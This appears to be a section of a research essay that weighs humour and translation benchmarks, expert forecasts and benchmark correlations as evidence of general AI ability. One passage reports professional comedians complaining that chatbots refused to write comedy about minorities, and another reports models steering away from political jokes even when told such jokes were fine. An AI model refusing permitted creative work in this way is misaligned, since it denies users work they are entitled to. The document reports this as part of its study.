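Ranking captions depends on taste, and so does choosing between two correct explanations. To test comprehension alone, Narad and colleagues wrote 499 short statements about roughly 300 captioned cartoons for HumorBench. Each statement gives one fact that a correct explanation must include. For the weasel cartoon, the facts are that people call politicians weasels and that the word has two meanings. A model reads a description of the cartoon and explains the joke in up to 200 words, and GPT-4o checks whether the explanation covers each statement. A former cartoon editor of *The New Yorker* reviewed 30 of the statements and found them all fair.

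OpenAI's o3 covered 87.5% of the statements, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, at around 80%. Narad and colleagues treat these scores as upper limits because GPT-4o was a lenient marker. Compared with human experts, it passed 14.8% of the answers that should have failed and failed 6.5% of those that should have passed. But leniency matters little when few answers are wrong. If *t* is the true share of correct answers, the expected score is

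score = 0.935*t* + 0.148(1 − *t*)

A score of 87.5% then corresponds to a *t* of about 92%. If the marker made errors at the same rates on o3's answers, o3 did slightly better than its score. The marker overstates a model's performance only for scores below about 69%.

o3 scored 60% on the 100 statements that models missed most often. In one of these cartoons, a shark with a swimmer on its back asks another shark for help with "the groceries". Only 40% of models mentioned that the swimmer is the groceries. Some may have missed the joke, but others may have left this out because it is obvious, as a person might. In another, a distressed elf at a laptop says that a message from Santa goes "way, way beyond jolly", and no model explained that Santa was making an advance on an employee. Nobody has published a human score for HumorBench, so it is unclear how many people would have mentioned these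 points.

HumorBench also offers some evidence on how closely understanding humour is related to other abilities. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason by practising only on science, mathematics and programming, explained jokes much better than the model it was built from. Models that scored high on HumorBench also tended to score high on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles (a rank correlation of 0.94), and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (0.74). Judging by the reported significance levels, these correlations come from only about six and nine models respectively. Still, the results suggest that working out a joke uses the same kind of reasoning as working out a puzzle, as people who proposed humour as a sign of general intelligence would expect.

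### Puns that no longer work

A system that has seen thousands of jokes may learn what they look like without learning what makes them work. One way to find out is to break a joke and see whether the system notices. Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, took 200 puns and replaced the crucial word in each. One of them was "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on":

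| New ending | What the researchers changed |
| --- | --- |
| wyvern | A word with a similar meaning to "dragon" |
| prolong | A word with a similar meaning to "drag on" |
| brag gone | Words with a similar sound |
| tick | A random word |

None of these endings has the double meaning that a pun needs. The seven models, all from 2024 or early 2025, still called many of the broken sentences puns. GPT-4o did best overall, but it rejected only 33% of the sentences with similar-sounding replacements and 59% of those in the "prolong" group. All the models rejected at least 80% of random sentences, so they were not answering yes to everything.

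Part of the problem is that many puns follow a formula, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest." Zangari and Marcuzzo found six such formulas in a widely used collection of puns and ordinary sentences. Of the 173 test sentences that used one, 171 were puns, so a model could do well by recognising the formula. The researchers then built a set in which half the sentences with each formula were not puns, such as "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic." On the old collection, 98% of the sentences that GPT-4o labelled as puns were puns. On the new set, the figure fell to 80%, and it fell by a similar amount for the other models.

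An older and much smaller model, RoBERTa, shows how little comprehension the old collection demands. The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of sentences labelled as puns that are puns, with recall *R*, the share of puns that the model finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

After training on part of the old collection, RoBERTa got an F1 of 92.5% on the rest, close to GPT-4o's best of 93.0%. On two newer sets, which pair each pun with a version altered to remove the joke, RoBERTa fell to 64% and 66%. A program that answered "pun" every time would get 67%, because half the sentences are puns (*P* = 0.5 and *R* = 1). RoBERTa had therefore learned almost nothing about telling a pun from an altered version. GPT-4o's best scores on the newer sets were 87% and 83%, so it had learned much more than the formulas.

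The broken puns are weaker evidence of misunderstanding than the scores suggest, because nobody gave people the same test. A reader who knows the original may hear "brag gone" as a clumsy pun on "drag on". The models may also have corrected the sentences as they read them, as people do with misprints, or assumed that someone who asks whether a sentence contains a pun probably has one in mind. But the models' justifications do contain real errors. English speakers examined 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and found that in 66 the context did not support a meaning that the model had proposed. In 50, the two words did not sound or look enough alike for a pun.

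Requiring the models to name the two words on which a pun depended also made them more careful, raising the share of their "pun" answers that were right by about ten points on the set of formulas. *A good pun is its own reword* (2024) found language models competitive with people at explaining puns. A model that explains real puns well can thus be just as confident when explaining a pun that isn't there, much as models in the meme experiments reported figurative meaning in memes that had none.

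### Predicting what people will find funny

In the party game *Cards Against Humanity*, a player reads a sentence with a blank and chooses the funniest card to fill it, often something rude. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) had five models play 4,947 rounds that people had already played online, with ten cards to choose from in each. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They picked the same card as the human player between 13% and 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random choice. A rule that ignores the sentence and picks whichever card has won most often in other games matched the human player 19% of the time.

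These scores are low, but even a perfect judge of humour would score far below 100%, because players disagree. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of players who would choose card *i* in a given round. Two players then agree with probability Σ*p*ᵢ², while a program that always picks the most popular card is right with probability max *p*ᵢ, which is at least as high. Suppose 25% of players would choose the favourite and the rest would spread evenly over the other nine cards. Two players would agree only 12.5% of the time, and a program that always picked the favourite would be right 25% of the time. A model that scored 18% would then predict a player's choice better than another player could. The real figures are unknown, because the game's records contain only one player's choice for each round.

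The models agreed with one another more than with people, with each pair of models choosing the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds. Some of this comes from biases unrelated to the joke. DeepSeek favoured the third card in the list and Grok the last. All five models also chose cards about the body more often than people did, and cards about politics or identity less often. Fettach and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages jokes on those subjects.

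Shared taste among models is a problem for researchers who use models as judges. In *HumorRank* (2026), two language models judged jokes by nine others and produced almost the same rankings (a correlation of 0.89), but this agreement may only reflect shared taste. *HumorRank* also compared the models' judgments with people's. When both jokes were funny, people agreed with the models about as much as they agreed with each other. That is a low standard, since three people who compared 60 pairs of jokes for *HumorGen* (2026) agreed on only 32% of them.

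### Audience ratings of machine-made jokes

Recent models can write text in the form of a joke on almost any subject. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) gives examples based on a headline about the European Union's failure to regulate AI. In Gemini 3 Pro's version, the robot uprising has stalled because the killbots must click "Accept All Cookies" before they can fire. The joke combines two familiar things, European website rules and films about murderous robots, but only an audience can show whether it is funny.

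Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, compared models with people at *oogiri*, a Japanese game in which players give a funny answer to a prompt. For the prompt "a taxi driver who has awakened", one answer has the driver offer to make the traffic jam "disappear". The researchers used 200 prompts from two websites where enthusiasts compete for votes. Four Japanese speakers rated each answer from 0 to 4 for several qualities:

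| Answer | Funniness | Novelty | Relatability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.63 | 2.62 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.32 | 2.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.28 | 1.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.23 | 1.83 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.14 | 1.51 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came so close to the average human answer that the difference could be due to chance. The gap to the top answers is much larger, but those had beaten at least nine others on one website and at least 99 on the other, while each model had a single attempt. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, such selection puts the best of ten on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred 2.5 above it.

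When Sakabe and colleagues had the models rate the answers, the models' scores agreed only weakly with people's. The models gave most weight to novelty, whereas people cared most about whether they could relate to the answer. A model could write a hundred answers in a minute, but it would then have to pick the best one, so poor judgement may limit how funny it can be even if some of its jokes are excellent.

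### Average memes and the best memes

*One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (Wu, Weber and Müller, 2025) compared memes made by people, by GPT-4o and by people working with GPT-4o. Participants had up to five minutes to write as many captions about work, food or sports as they could for a popular template, and then chose their three favourites. Some could ask GPT-4o for ideas. The model also wrote captions by itself. The researchers took 150 memes from each source, and 98 other people each rated 50 of the memes for how funny, creative and shareable they were.

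The memes that GPT-4o made alone had the highest average on all three scales. Their lead over memes by people working alone was statistically reliable on every scale, while their lead over memes by human–AI teams was reliable only for humour and creativity. Most of the advantage came from memes about work, and there was no reliable difference for sports or food. People with access to GPT-4o came up with more ideas than people working alone and felt they had made less effort, but their memes were no better. Fewer than half of them exchanged more than one message with the model.

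People still made most of the four funniest memes. A source can have a higher average rating but produce fewer of the best memes if its quality varies less. Suppose ratings are normally distributed, averaging 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4 for a machine's memes and 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8 for people's. Only about one in 740 of the machine's memes would score above 4.4, compared with one in 25 of people's. In that case, the machine would be the better source of a usable meme made quickly, but collecting a large number from people would be more likely to yield a classic.

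Four memes are too few to show that this is what happened. If all three sources were equally likely to produce a top meme, people working alone would take at least three of the four places 11% of the time. Each meme also had only about eleven ratings, so luck affected which ones came top. The human baseline was low because the participants were paid online workers from 30 countries, writing to a deadline on subjects they had not chosen. The experiment shows that GPT-4o could beat such people on average in 2025, but not that it could beat the people whose memes spread around the world.

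### Comedians' experience

Professional comedians provide a higher standard. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Love and colleagues had twenty of them write material with ChatGPT or Google's Bard for about 45 minutes in 2023. All of them already used AI in their work, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than most comedians. They mostly enjoyed the session, and one said the model's details had sparked ideas. But most took no pride in the results, and one compared the chatbots' jokes to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The chatbots averaged 55 on a scale of support for creative work, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent.

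The comedians also complained about refusals. Comedy clubs tolerate swearing and offensive material, and performers from minorities often use it to mock prejudice or powerful people. The chatbots sometimes refused to write about minorities, which the comedians regarded as censorship. A chatbot cannot see who is speaking or who is in the audience, and both affect whether a line is cruel or affectionate. The comedians used models from 2023, and no comparable study has tested professionals with the systems of 2026.

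Performers have also tried a Turing test on stage. The improvised comedy troupe *Improbotics* includes actors who receive their lines from a chatbot through headphones, and the audience has to work out which actors these are. According to *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025), better language models should have made this harder, but the comedians confused audiences in another way, by learning to "sound like an AI". A wrong guess may therefore mean only that a human actor imitated a machine well. Asking the audience which performer was funnier would avoid that problem.

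### Humour as an indicator

People disagree about what is funny, so it is difficult to set a pass mark for writing jokes. Nobody can show that an audience was wrong not to laugh, in the way that a judge can show that a translator has misread a contract. The best organisers can do is specify in advance the audience, the human writers and how far the system must beat them. The result might not hold for other audiences, since a system that delighted readers of *The New Yorker* might fail in a comedy club in Osaka.

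Average ratings also favour jokes with broad appeal. Suppose everyone gives one joke 3 out of 5, while a fifth of the audience gives another joke 5 and the rest give it 2. The second joke averages only 2.6, although it is the only one anybody loved. Many comedians make a living from such jokes, and if a system learned to write them, average ratings could hide its success. A system that wrote only mild jokes about office life could come first and raise a false alarm. Organisers could reduce both errors by reporting the share of top ratings beside the average and by having fans of a style judge jokes in that style.

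Safety training can also cause a test to miss a model's ability, because the model may be able to write a joke that its developer has trained it not to write. The size of this effect is unclear. In the card game, the prompt told the models that political incorrectness was fine, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 made a choice in every round. The models still avoided politics and identity, though most chose more sexual jokes than people did. Developers could measure the effect by having the same audience rate jokes from a model before and after its safety training.

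Tests of explanation avoid most of these problems. Whether "weasel" has two meanings is not a matter of taste, and a model can explain an offensive joke without telling one. Safety training also seems to matter less in these tests. Shocking or toxic humour made up 26% of all the statements in HumorBench and 27% of those that models found hardest, so the models had no special difficulty with it. Explanation tests can still make a model look better at understanding jokes than it is, if it has read about the joke before or has learned to find a double meaning in everything. Testing it on new jokes, mixed with broken ones and ordinary sentences, would expose both problems.

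Explaining jokes is also a fairer requirement than writing them, since most adults can follow a popular cartoon but very few can write jokes like a professional. In recent years, the average *New Yorker* caption contest has attracted about 6,000 different captions for three places in the final, so a system that never reached the final could still be funnier than nearly everyone who entered.

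## Expert forecasts and comparisons with other abilities

If translation or humour required general intelligence, machines would reach human level in either one at about the same time as in most other mental work. This section compares that prediction with AI researchers' forecasts in surveys and with machines' actual results in other fields.

### Three translation tasks

In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, about a fifth of those they contacted. They asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, including three kinds of translation. They also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These are the years by which the respondents as a group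 saw a 50% chance of success:

| Task | Year |
| --- | --- |
| Translate most types of text between popular languages about as well as a bilingual person with no skill at translating | 2024 |
| Translate speech in a new language after learning it only from subtitled films | 2026 |
| Write a high school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 |
| Translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, using a single bilingual document | 2033 |
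| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2059 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |

The human baseline in the first row is low. In their summary, Grace and colleagues list translation among the activities in which AI would "outperform humans" by 2024, but the question only required a machine to equal an untrained bilingual. They did not ask when machines would match top professionals in well-known languages, which is the comparison the company Translated uses. None of the tasks involved jokes or memes.

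### An early step

High-level machine intelligence includes translation by definition, so it could not arrive before translation. But the respondents expected amateur-level translation a full 37 years earlier, which suggests they did not think it was AI-complete, since they would then have given both roughly the same date. They expected it at about the same time as automated telephone banking. They expected even the task that required matching a team of experts 28 years before high-level machine intelligence.

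The forecasts also imply how much the respondents should have read into success at translation. They gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and amateur-level translation a chance of roughly 50%. Since the first includes the second,

P(every task by 2025 | translation by 2025) ≈ 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20

By this calculation, learning that machines could translate would have raised the estimated probability that AI had surpassed humans from 10% to just 20%. The calculation is rough because only 42 people answered the translation question, and most of the other respondents answered different questions. The probability would have been higher than 20% for a less demanding goal, such as beating people at most tasks.

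The size of the gap also depends on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. These respondents forecast 122 years, compared with 45 years for every *task*, although the two events are nearly the same.

Respondents to later surveys still expected translation to come well before human-level AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a late 2019 survey whose respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the same date from 738 researchers in 2022, and 2047 from 2,778 researchers in 2023. The 2023 group expected all three translation tasks to be feasible within ten years, at least 14 years before their date for human-level AI. Feasible meant that a leading lab could do the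 task within a year if it chose to. The wording of the question again affected the forecasts, since high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away when people named the year for a given probability, and 34 when they named the probability for a given year.

### How the forecasts turned out

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts and marked amateur-level translation as not yet achieved. Machines have very probably achieved it since. The forecast question named Czech, Chinese and Arabic as examples of difficult languages. At WMT25, the best machine outscored a professional's translation into Czech and Chinese and came within two points of a professional's translation into Egyptian Arabic. An untrained bilingual might still notice what a machine misses, such as that the two nurses with the men's world record must be men, but the question was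 about most types of text. The predicted date of 2024 was therefore right to within about a year.

The two tasks with unfamiliar languages are harder to grade because WMT mostly tests systems on languages that already appear in their written training data, while these tasks require learning a language from films or from one document.

Alexander found the 2016 forecasts impressive overall, with six tasks achieved earlier than expected and six later. The 2022 forecasts were much worse. Respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had already beaten a former champion in 2019. About three months after the survey, ChatGPT achieved five tasks that respondents had thought were four to ten years away. The order in which they expected machines to master the tasks was only weakly correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

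Alexander suspects that respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as three for an easy task and five to ten for a harder one, regardless of when they were asked. The translation forecasts fit this explanation. Respondents who named a year for amateur-level translation said 2023 in the first survey and 2027 in the second, a later date even though machines were improving. If he is right, the forecasts reflect how hard translation sounded to researchers and are poor evidence of what it requires.

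The 2016 respondents were right about when amateur-level translation would arrive but wrong about how soon mathematics would follow. They expected publishable theorems 35 years after translation, but the two came within a few years of each other. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two results from 2026 that go well beyond an ordinary publishable theorem: formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The survey question required machines to work "routinely and autonomously", and people assisted with the Navier–Stokes work, so a strict judge might not count the milestone as met. Even so, these results came decades earlier than the forecast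 implied.

### Following a film and knowing when to laugh

The surveys left out humour, but a well-known bet includes it. In 2022 Gary Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against Elon Musk's claims about AI. He compiled five tasks with the computer scientist Ernest Davis and said that an AGI would have to manage at least three (Marcus, 2022). The first task involved watching films.

A film task is also part of a bet that Marcus made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their terms, published in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, require a system to watch a mainstream film it has never seen, without reading reviews, and to follow the plot twists and "know when to laugh". It must also summarise the film without spoilers or invented details, and answer questions about the characters' conflicts and motives.

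Using a new film reduces contamination. Knowing when to laugh also requires a system to notice jokes for itself, whereas a question about why a cartoon is funny reveals that there is a joke. Marcus and Brundage leave the scoring to their judges, who could compare the moments a system marks as funny with the moments when a cinema audience laughed. They would have to penalise false marks as well as missed jokes. If an audience laughs during a fifth of a comedy's ten-second stretches, a system that marks every stretch will catch every laugh but be wrong four times out of five. The judges would also need to know how well one viewer's laughter matches everyone else's, since people in the same cinema often laugh at different things.

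The film is one of ten tasks, which Marcus and Brundage group by the level of human ability they require:

| Level | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; follow a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines |
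| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-standard books; write Oscar-standard screenplays; make Nobel-standard discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, in the opinion of judges both men accept. Marcus will then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, Brundage should expect the bet to favor him only if he thinks the chance of eight successes is above 20,000/22,000, or 91%.

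They agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Their rules are meant to exclude collections of specialized systems, so ten completely separate systems would not count. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but only with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

Success with the film would bring Brundage only a little closer to winning the bet. Even if AI did all six tasks in the first two rows, he would still need two of the four in the last row. Converting proofs looks the most achievable of these, given the recent computer-checked results. The judges will count it if a system succeeds on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. That would bring the total to seven, so he would also need a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery produced with little or no human involvement. Almost nobody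 can produce one of these, so Brundage could lose even if AI matched ordinary adults and experts at every task on the list.

In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. That forecast predates the mathematical results of 2026, and the bet still has about 13 months to run.

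### How far benchmark scores rise together

Evidence from many benchmarks can show whether a system that improves at one task usually improves at others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a single capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and found the values that best fitted

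score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and a larger slope makes the score rise faster around that point. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65.

This simple formula explains on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. A model's general level is therefore a good predictor of its score on a particular test, and its score on one test should also help predict its general level to some extent. This agrees with the HumorBench results, in which models that explained cartoons well also tended to do well on visual puzzles and science questions.

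The formula also shows how models could succeed at translation early even if all their abilities rose together. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year. If two benchmarks have the same slope but one is a unit more difficult, models should reach any given score on the harder one about 1 / 0.55 = 1.8 years later, so success on the easier one would be an early warning of success on the harder one.

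There are two reasons to be careful with this evidence. The first is that newer models are better at almost everything, which by itself produces high correlations. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size predicts vocabulary very well, but among ten-year-olds it predicts almost nothing. Similarly, a translation score may distinguish a model of 2023 from one of 2025 without distinguishing between two models released in the same month. The unexplained variation is also large enough to matter. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, an *R*² of 0.71 leaves a typical error of

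20 × √(1 − 0.71) ≈ 11 points

which is more than most of the gaps between people and the best machines at WMT25. The other reason is that the collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so it offers little direct evidence about translation or humour.

### What else the systems could do

A more direct approach is to look at what systems could do when they first matched people at translation or humour. Ho and colleagues provide a rough measure for software, because their capability scores closely track the length of the tasks, mostly in programming, that models can complete. They measure length by how long a task takes a person:

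minutes ≈ e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

This gives about 8 minutes for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 and about three hours for GPT-5. The table sets these figures beside the results on translation and memes:

| Year | Translation or humour | Other abilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Microsoft's system matches professionals on single sentences of Chinese news | None, since the system could only translate |
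| 2024 | Judges rank machines above agency translators in three language pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet completes software tasks of about 8 minutes |
| 2025 | The best machine matches or beats the human translation in most WMT25 language pairs | GPT-5 completes software tasks of about three hours; Google DeepMind reports gold-medal performance at the finals of a world programming contest |
| 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro very probably beats frequent internet users on questions about meme clips | AI contributes to major results in mathematics |

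Taking the 2018 result as a sign of general intelligence would have been a mistake, but the 2024 result looks more like an early sign of it. At that time, general models could match hired translators but could not do programming work that takes a person a morning. Two years later, they were helping to settle some of the hardest questions in mathematics.

Humour seems to have come later and closer in time to those achievements, but the dates are less reliable. They show when researchers tested models against a human baseline, and models may have understood memes as well as people did some time before then.

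### Easy questions that strong models miss

The right-hand column of the table lists only successes. To look for weaknesses, Kelly and colleagues wrote questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Their exam has 544 questions, in groups of four close variants, and they gave it to 18 models.

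The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols.

The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, so its results exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. *HumanSightBench* (2026) supports the finding about pictures. Models showed consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 questions, which were chosen because ordinary people can answer them reliably.

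A text-only translation test cannot detect this problem, because a system could match the best translators in every language and still miscount the mugs in a picture. A meme test is somewhat better, since some jokes depend on a small detail of the picture, but many can be understood from the caption and a familiar template alone.

Such lapses could keep a system from replacing people in work that involves many small judgements, even if its general capability is superhuman. If a job has 100 steps and a system gets each right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it will finish without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100). People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would measure how often they finish the same 100 steps without one.

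### Specialists and general models

Translation is better evidence of wider ability if the leading systems are general ones. At WMT25, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, was ahead of systems built for translation in most language pairs. This is expected from Bar-Hillel's argument, because a model that has learned about law, medicine and sport can use that knowledge when it translates.

Translated's results, by contrast, suggest that translation scores can keep rising without any general progress. In the company's own blind tests, its specialist model Lara 3 outperformed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The company improved Lara using professional reviewers' corrections, and there is no reason to think that such training makes a model better at mathematics or programming.

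These results are compatible. Lara is itself a language model, so it may owe much of its skill to the same kind of broad training that general models receive, with the corrections adding the last few points. The choice of texts also matters. Lara did far worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the deliberately difficult texts of the Last Translation Benchmark, though the version tested there may have been older than Lara 3. Business sentences seldom require inferences such as working out that two nurses must be men, so a specialist model can translate them very well without much general reasoning.

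Specialised training has similar effects in humour. Vural and colleagues' caption model beat o3 at ranking captions but not at matching them to cartoons.

Ho and colleagues' method can help detect such cases by comparing a model's score with the score expected from its general capability. They found that Claude models did better than expected on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, which they regard as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code. The same could be done for translation by estimating a system's capability from other benchmarks. For example, a system might be expected to translate 60% of a set of difficult texts acceptably. If it manages 62%, its translation has improved about as much as its other abilities. If it manages 85%, its developer has probably trained it specially for translation, and the extra 25 points are not evidence of ability at anything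 else.
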